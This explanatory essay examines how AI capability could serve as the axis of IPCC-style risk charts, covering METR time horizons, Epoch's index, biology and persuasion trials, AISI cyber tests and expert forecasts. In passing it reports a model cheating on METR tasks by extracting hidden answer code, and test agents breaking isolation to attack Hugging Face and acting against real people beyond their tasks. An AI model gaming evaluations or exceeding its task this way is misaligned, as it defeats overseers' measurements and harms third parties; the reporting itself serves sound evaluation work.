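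More recently, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

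Suppose better methods let developers reach the same capability each year with a third of the compute needed the year before. After two years, 10²⁵ operations would be enough to reach a capability that took 9 × 10²⁵ at the start. All the colours on a compute axis would have to move down every year, even if the risks at a given capability stayed the same. The climate equivalent would be if a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted each year caused three times as much warming as a tonne emitted the year before.

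Compute figures are also hard to get because the leading developers rarely publish them. The blogger thezvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic gave METR data on its training compute but, before the report came out, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, has proposed a measure closer to the model itself: perplexity in pretraining. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, it published figures on how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and called on other developers to do the same. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. Any developer can calculate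 this, but the results are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and divides it into tokens in the same way. Pretraining perplexity also leaves out the gains from later training and tools, which have produced much of the recent progress.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure expresses capability as the length of a task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives each AI model six attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results:

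p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. With b = 1 and a horizon of 8 hours, a model would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

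In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), about 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

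Hours of human work are easier to picture than points on an index, which is probably why the measure became so popular. But the tasks can be too easy for the models being tested. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Most of its original tasks had taken people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Locating the curve requires failures as well as successes. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and b = 1. A model that completes eight out of ten of them has a horizon of 64 hours. If it completes nine, the horizon is 144 hours, and if it completes all ten, the horizon has no upper limit.

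The November update includes much longer tasks, which should raise the ceiling for a while. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of their METR post that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". METR has to find new tasks whenever models master the old ones, whereas the same thermometers will still work at 2°C of warming. New tasks can also change old results. When METR (2026) switched to a larger task set in January, it re-estimated many earlier models, and GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours. Improvements to temperature records, by contrast, barely change burning-ember diagrams.

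METR (2026) ran into a different problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

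There may be no single right way to score those runs for a risk chart. A model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can write the program, so the run should count as a failure if the chart is meant to measure how much useful work the model can do. But the model did find and exploit a weakness in a computer system, which is relevant to cybersecurity risk.

The human times are uncertain too. METR treats its average for each task as exact, but often only a few people have attempted the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in late November, finds that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all wrong by about as much as one person typically differs from another. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

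With one doubling every four months, these uncertainties can be expressed as months of progress:

| Reason for the uncertainty | Lowest and highest value | Progress between them |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical error, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 and 66 hours | 15 months |
| Scoring of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 and more than 270 hours | More than 18 months |
| Systematic error in the human times, any model | 2.3 times lower and 2.3 times higher than the estimate | 10 months |

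This has a limited effect on forecasts. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. But an ember depends on how long the horizon actually is. If a risk became high at a horizon of 40 hours, nobody could tell from the June results whether GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was well below 40 hours or far above it.

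Equal steps on the axis aren't equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A risk transition that looks long on this axis might represent very little progress in AI.

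### Test tasks and real work

Impact studies are useful for a chart only if the chart's axis corresponds to what happens outside the test. Witkin thinks, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR's tasks are too contrived for this and its sample of people is too small and biased. He points out that a computer scores every task automatically, that no task involves working or competing with other agents, and that mistakes rarely have consequences. METR acknowledges these limits. It has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

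OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's coding agents completed 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By this estimate, agents failed more than half the time on tasks of only a few hours, while METR's tests put the horizon at about a working week. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

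Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data like these that the gap between benchmark-based forecasts and real performance is large and growing. He is probably right that performance is much lower in real work. It is harder to judge whether the gap is growing, because researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. METR's newer tests support his general point. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

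Developers can also train models to score well on a particular test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests. A developer could train a model on such contests and lengthen its horizon without making it much better at anything else.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An index that combines many tests should be harder to game. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, puts models on a single scale by combining their scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The idea comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

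s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the known scores together. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%.

This method deals quite well with the problem of ceilings. A model from 2023 would score close to zero on the hardest benchmarks of 2026, and a model from 2026 would get nearly everything right on the old ones, so comparing the two directly would reveal little. But models released in between have been tested on both kinds of benchmark, and the index can use their scores to link the two. Epoch has also moved to a Bayesian version of the method. Barry says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

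The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. The equal spacing is also partly a product of the formula. In the example, going from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% both count as ten points because of the shape of the curve, not because anyone has shown that they take the same improvement in ability. A degree of warming has a physical size that doesn't depend on the choice of formula. On an ECI axis, a different formula could stretch one risk transition and shrink another.

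Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, shortly after its release in September 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested these two and four other models on Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

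Developers also calculate their own versions of the index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch's. METR found that Anthropic's version, which includes models Anthropic has never released, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Thezvi notes that the public models alone could be read as a steady rate with one jump, and that the acceleration is clear only with the internal models included.

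The world has only one global temperature at any time, but it has no single AI capability score, because some company has a better model internally than the best public one. The public may learn the internal model's score only months later, if at all. Someone worried about misuse by the public would want the chart to show the public model's score, while someone worried about what happens inside a laboratory would want the internal model's.

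The ECI and the time horizon both show fast progress, but they confirm each other less strongly than two independent instruments would. Both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, and developers can train their models most easily on those tasks.

### One model, two scores

Every score measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages what it keeps in its working memory. METR chooses a harness for each model after trying the model out on a small set of tasks. If a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with a standard harness used for every model, and 95% with one its developer built to help it remember earlier steps, the same model has two positions on the capability axis.

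The standard harness makes comparisons between models fairer, because they all get the same help. But the higher score seems more relevant to a chart of risk, since a person who wants to cause harm will use whatever software works best. Even that score may be too low for some models, because somebody could write a better harness a year after a model's release. The model would then move up the axis without any new training.

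### What a capability score leaves out

Even a perfect capability score would not show who can use a model or for what. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to all paying subscribers, while Mythos is for organisations that apply through dedicated programmes for work in cybersecurity or the life sciences. The two would have almost the same position on a capability axis, but someone with a stolen Mythos account could do much more damage than someone with a Fable subscription. Anyone drawing an AI ember would therefore have to include limits on who gets access among the safeguards they assume.

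A test that gives one copy of a model one task also fails to capture what many copies can do together. In an experiment described by Anthropic, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies working around the clock for eight days, and produced a working operating system. That could amount to some 8,000 days of continuous work, or about 22 years. Not everyone can afford to run AI on this scale. At OpenAI, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, while the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more. A well-funded group may therefore be able to do far more than an ordinary user with the same model.

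The same capability score can also correspond to a much higher risk when an open-weight model reaches it. The developer of a hosted model can monitor users, block accounts and withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the files. Users can also often remove the safeguards with a little extra training.

The lag between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open one is better measured in months than in points. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, an open model six months behind scores 7 points lower. If progress doubled in speed, the same six months would correspond to 14 points, and open models might seem to be falling further behind even though the lag had not changed. For a government or a software company, the lag is roughly the time available to prepare before a capability becomes impossible to withdraw. The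 climate chart marks the present with a single dashed line, but an AI chart would need at least two markers, one for closed models and one for open models.

### One axis or several

The remaining candidate is a score in a single domain. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cybersecurity tasks and estimates the length of task they can complete, measured by how long an expert would take. Epoch publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics, a record when Epoch published it, but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

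Those figures are a good argument for separate axes. Astra is two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the general index but three points behind it in software engineering, so no fixed factor like the 1.44 for the sea surface could convert the general score into the software score. If a risk depended on software skill, a chart that used the general index as its axis would put the two models in the wrong order.

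The IPCC has already done something similar in a few of its embers, which use sea-level rise or carbon dioxide concentration as the axis instead of temperature because those are closer to the cause of the harm. Domain scores are also closer to what developers can control. A developer can't easily reduce a model's general capability, but it can restrict the model's use in cybersecurity or biology, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

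Separate axes don't remove the difficulties of measurement. Cyber tests, like other tests, have ceilings and depend on the harness. They may also have fewer tasks, which makes the results noisier, and developers may not publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including one based on a contest to train a small language model quickly, to find out whether the model would speed up AI research. The tasks suited that purpose, but five tasks chosen to answer one question are hard to place on a scale that other people could use for other models.

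The main drawback of giving each ember its own axis is that readers could no longer compare the bars by height. The IPCC's diagram shows that unique and threatened systems reach high risk at a lower temperature than global aggregate impacts. If one AI ember had hours of cyber work on its axis and another had a score on biology questions, the heights at which they turned red would not be comparable. Marking the same few models on every axis would restore some of the comparison, because readers could see which colour each risk had reached by the time of GPT-6 Astra. This would work only for models with a score in every domain, and even the general measures have gaps. In the summer of 2026, METR's list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

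## Trials, tests, incidents and expert estimates: where AI risk has been seen to rise

Even with an agreed axis, colouring an ember requires evidence. On the climate charts, yellow requires impacts that scientists have detected and attributed to climate change, and red requires severe and widespread impacts. The evidence on AI comes from controlled trials, capability tests, incidents, developers' declarations and experts' estimates. Nobody designed these to colour a chart, and some suit that purpose much better than others.

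### Novices in a biology laboratory

A common worry is that AI could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The volunteers had eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless. Half of the volunteers, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI models. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

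Five of the 76 people with only the internet finished the three core tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%). The researchers had assumed rates of 19% and 40% when they planned the trial. With so few successes, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by about two and a half.

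Other measures slightly favoured AI. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of that group succeeded at growing human cells, against 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

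The volunteers' difficulties were partly practical. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. People who used AI more were no better at growing cells than people who used it less. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks.

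Evidence from planning exercises and computer-based tasks is mixed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an earlier exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which 45 people drew up plans for a biological attack. The teams with AI didn't score significantly higher than those with only the internet. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI enabled people with limited training to perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. If both 2026 papers are right, the models were already supplying much of the knowledge, and the main obstacle was carrying out the laboratory work.

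### Why the null result sets no limit for newer models

The laboratory trial measured the effect of models from mid-2025, so on an ember diagram it is a single observation at a low level of capability. Similarly, a survey of coral reefs at 0.5°C of warming could find them healthy without showing what would happen at 1.5°C.

The trial's result is also hard to extrapolate because success depended on several steps in a row. If a novice has a 40% chance at each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%, about the same as in the trial. If better assistance raises the chance at each step to 60%, the overall chance rises to 22%, and at 80% it reaches 51%. But if AI helps only with the first two steps and the third remains nearly impossible, the overall chance hardly changes until a model can help with the third as well, so a trial could show little improvement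 just before a steep rise.

Leading models have become much better at software tasks since mid-2025, but nobody knows how much of that progress carries over to helping with cell cultures. No team seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists. Hong and colleagues note that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask better follow-up questions, so the same model might help them more. They warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". A panel could reasonably use the trial to keep an ember for novices white at the level of mid-2025 models, but it doesn't show where the colour should change.

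### Persuasion: a clear effect without a clear harm

The evidence on persuasion comes from much larger experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI model or a person who argued for it.

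The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed it by 4.1 points.

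In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people to AI or human persuaders at random, which climate scientists can rarely do with what they study, so they can attribute the difference to AI with great confidence. But donating to Save the Children or changing one's mind about a policy isn't a harm. The experiments show that somebody could use AI to manipulate people effectively, but not that anybody has damaged an election or a person's finances this way.

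Most of the effect also faded. By September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single conversation may therefore do little lasting harm, but someone who talks to a chatbot every day, or shortly before voting, could be affected much more.

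AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the length and speed of human messages, AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A limit on message length could therefore reduce the risk from a model without changing its capability score, so general capability might be a poor choice of axis for charting this risk.

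### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer networks that it builds for the purpose. One simulated attack has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview 22, with Mythos Preview completing the whole attack in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts.

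The difference between three and six successes is weak evidence by itself. If both versions had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, a gap at least that large would still appear about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also solved a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

Small improvements at each step compound over a long attack, as they do in laboratory work. If a model has a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and can't retry, it completes the whole attack 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 72% of the time. A measure of average progress can therefore rise slowly while the chance of completing the whole attack rises quickly.

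In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder network, which it had spent five months building, with stronger protection and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, which is compatible with a true success rate above about 78%.

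GPT-6 Astra scores only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's general index, or about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate. On this one network, then, success went from never to always over a very short stretch of the axis. Other networks have different weaknesses and would be breached at different levels of capability, so an ember covering all of them would change colour more gradually, like the one for large-scale singular events.

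The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI responding to the attack, and one important security feature was off. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards too, so the results don't describe the publicly available versions.

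AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This fairly describes what the models can do, since bigger budgets or human guidance might improve their results, but it doesn't establish a minimum for the damage they would do outside the laboratory. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

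*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats a dangerous capability as a hazard, which may lead to an event, such as an attack, and then to a consequence, such as injury or financial loss. AISI's tests are evidence about the hazard. In an ember chart, they would serve the same purpose as climate models by helping a panel project risk at higher levels of capability, but they can't show that harm has already occurred.

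Sceptics cited by Epoch AI argue that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch didn't cause a catastrophe. This is some evidence that capability doesn't immediately lead to harm, but it doesn't show why. Safeguards may have worked, defenders may have fixed their systems in time, or attackers may have needed longer to learn how to use the model.

### What "detected and attributed" means for AI

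In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. It also found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

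For four days, the public knew about the breach but not its cause. OpenAI could find the cause because it had records of what its agents had done. A criminal who uses AI has good reason not to keep or share such records. The best-documented incidents are therefore likely to come from developers' and governments' own tests, even if incidents also happen elsewhere.

AISI had such an incident itself during one of its cyber tests, when agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls and resumed most of its testing by October.

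Investigators of a cyberattack use "attribution" to mean finding out who was responsible, while climate scientists use it to mean comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The Hugging Face breach can be attributed to the agents fairly easily in both senses, because they carried out the attack themselves and it would not have happened without them.

Attacks by people who use AI are harder to attribute to AI in the way that climate scientists attribute events to climate change. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget adds that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. These attacks did harm, but the reports don't establish that the attackers would have failed without AI.

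Climate scientists have a formula for this kind of problem, which they use for extreme events such as heatwaves. If p₀ is the probability of the event without climate change and p₁ the probability with it, the fraction attributable to climate change is

1 − p₀/p₁

Suppose attackers would succeed in 10% of their attempts without AI and 14% with it. If AI never causes an attack to fail, then 1 − 10/14, or 29%, of the successful AI-assisted attacks would have failed without AI, though nobody could tell which ones. If AI raised the success rate to 50%, the share would be 80%.

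The formula requires an estimate of uplift, the extra success that people achieve because they have AI. AISI's test of the hardened network doesn't provide one, because AISI ran the models alone and didn't measure how much they could help a human attacker. Researchers have run an uplift trial in biology, but there is no known attack to apply it to. Cybersecurity, where there are attacks, has no comparable trial.

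A panel would also have to decide what counts as an impact. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Suppose an agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, but nobody lost money, data or medical care. That would be a serious security failure and may well be illegal, but it would be closer to a near miss than to the kind of impact that turns a climate ember yellow. Near misses are still useful because they show how an accident could happen and which safeguards failed.

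The case for yellow is therefore strongest for agents that act beyond their instructions. There is a real victim and a documented cause, and several organisations have reported similar incidents. Crime by people who use AI has clearly done harm, but we don't know how much of that harm is due to AI. Red would require severe and widespread harm, and a handful of known breaches doesn't establish that in either case.

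### The levels that developers declare

Developers have their own scales for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's runs from High to Critical. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first model it had launched at that level, and described this as a precaution. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity.

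The seven months between the two declarations may overstate how long it took to get from the first level to the second, because OpenAI declared the first as a precaution, possibly before the model had reached it. A burning-ember diagram would use dots to show the difference in confidence between the two declarations, but OpenAI's scale has no such marks.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework counts a model as Critical if, among other possibilities, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. AISI's December test came close to that description, so it gives OpenAI's judgement some outside support, although AISI tested only one network and nobody was defending it.

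Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known types and CB-2 for novel ones. In June 2026 it held that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A model below CB-2 can still be dangerous. The system card, or published safety assessment, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

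This is consistent with the laboratory trial, because Hong and colleagues studied novices using models that were a year older. It also shows how much the risk depends on who is using the model. A panel would have to draw either a single ember for biological weapons that covers both an undergraduate and a well-funded team, or one for each.

Developers have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, including the results of tests on unreleased models. But they also have commercial reasons to reach a convenient answer, and each company sets its own thresholds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic objection that under these frameworks certain capabilities trigger certain safeguards, but nobody measures the risk itself. A developer therefore can't tell how far its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they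 are sufficient.

For the same reason, "Critical" shouldn't be read as purple. The label describes what a model could do, whereas an ember should show the risk that remains under stated safeguards. OpenAI began to release Astra two days after declaring the model Critical, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Researchers can ask experts how likely a catastrophic harm is when it hasn't happened yet. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with a strong forecasting record. They asked for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then asked how that estimate would change if AI could do certain things or if governments and companies took certain precautions.

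The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the experts' median answers:

| Assumption | Annual risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and checks on DNA orders | 0.4% |

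A constant annual risk of 0.3% would amount to about 3% over ten years, and one of 1.5% to about 14%. The precautions in the last row would undo nearly nine-tenths of the increase in the row above. They include rules that keep the best models closed, protection against attempts to get around safeguards, and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. An ember for this risk would therefore need at least two bars, like the IPCC's embers for heat and health.

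Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the experts' reasoning, the risk should then have been close to 1.5%.

A later survey didn't confirm this. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 forecasters, including biosecurity experts and virologists, while the trial by Hong and colleagues was in progress or awaiting publication. Their median estimate for a very similar outbreak was still 0.3%. The two surveys questioned different groups, and some forecasters may have expected safeguards to help. Even so, experts' answers about a hypothetical test score seem to be a poor guide to what experts will think once a model reaches that score.

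The same forecasters who had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test overestimated how much it would help novices with lab work in the trial. Their median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, thirty kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 5% of people succeeded without AI and 25% with it. Their median estimate was then 0.7%. A fivefold increase in novices' success would therefore roughly double the estimated risk of an outbreak, perhaps because an attacker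 needs much more than laboratory skill.

Estimates varied widely around the medians. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the annual risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. A forecaster who started at 0.005% and thought AI had multiplied the risk by five would arrive at 0.025%, still far below another's starting estimate of 1%. If a panel coloured an ember by the absolute level of risk, these two would disagree about the colour even if they agreed about AI's effect. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, after the forecasters had seen the trial's results and each other's answers. As with the IPCC's land panel, they may have learned something or moved towards the group.

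### From test scores to expected losses

Murray and colleagues have tried to connect capability scores directly to harm. They built nine models of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by leading state agencies. Each calculates an expected annual loss:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Experts estimate how each factor changes when AI can solve harder tasks from two sets of cybersecurity problems. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tested the idea earlier in a smaller pilot. These models relate harm to a score, so they come closer than any other evidence on AI to what a burning-ember diagram requires.

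In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $100,000 of damage per success. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by 30%, the loss rises to about $28.6 million, since 1.3⁴ is about 2.86. If one expert's estimate of each factor is twice another's, their estimates of the total will differ by a factor of 16.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They made two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. For the other scenarios, the researchers used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

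In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. It lowered the loss in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think the decreases were partly an artefact, because the simulated experts sometimes gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out the rare, very costly attacks.

In the ransomware scenario, where the two groups could be compared, human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities. But the human experts expected AI to increase total losses far more, in some cases over ten times as much. They also disagreed widely about numbers of attackers and sizes of losses, and disagreed more as the test problems got harder. Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was only a third of the figure without it.

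Murray and colleagues call their exact numbers illustrative and advise against using them for decisions. That seems right, since most of the numbers come from a model simulating experts. The method is more promising than the results because it requires people to state which factor they think AI will change, so two experts can find out whether they disagree about the number of criminals or the size of the ransom.

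Their models also have an upper limit, which they call saturation, where AI can solve every problem in the two test sets. The score can't rise beyond that point, so the models can't show any further increase in risk. Saturation was hypothetical in 2025 but may better describe late 2026.

### Where the evidence is missing

Chin's list of catastrophic AI risks includes several for which there is much less evidence than for biology and cybersecurity, such as a gradual loss of human control over society and conflict between states. The table adds persuasion to his list and leaves out environmental damage. A dash means none of the studies, incidents or declarations above covers that combination, although other work may exist. It doesn't mean the risk is low.

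| Risk | Controlled trials | Capability tests | Incidents | Developers' levels | Expert estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Novices with mid-2025 models; no clear benefit | Strong results on computer-based tasks | – | Anthropic: CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | 0.3% a year, up to 1.5% with more capable AI |
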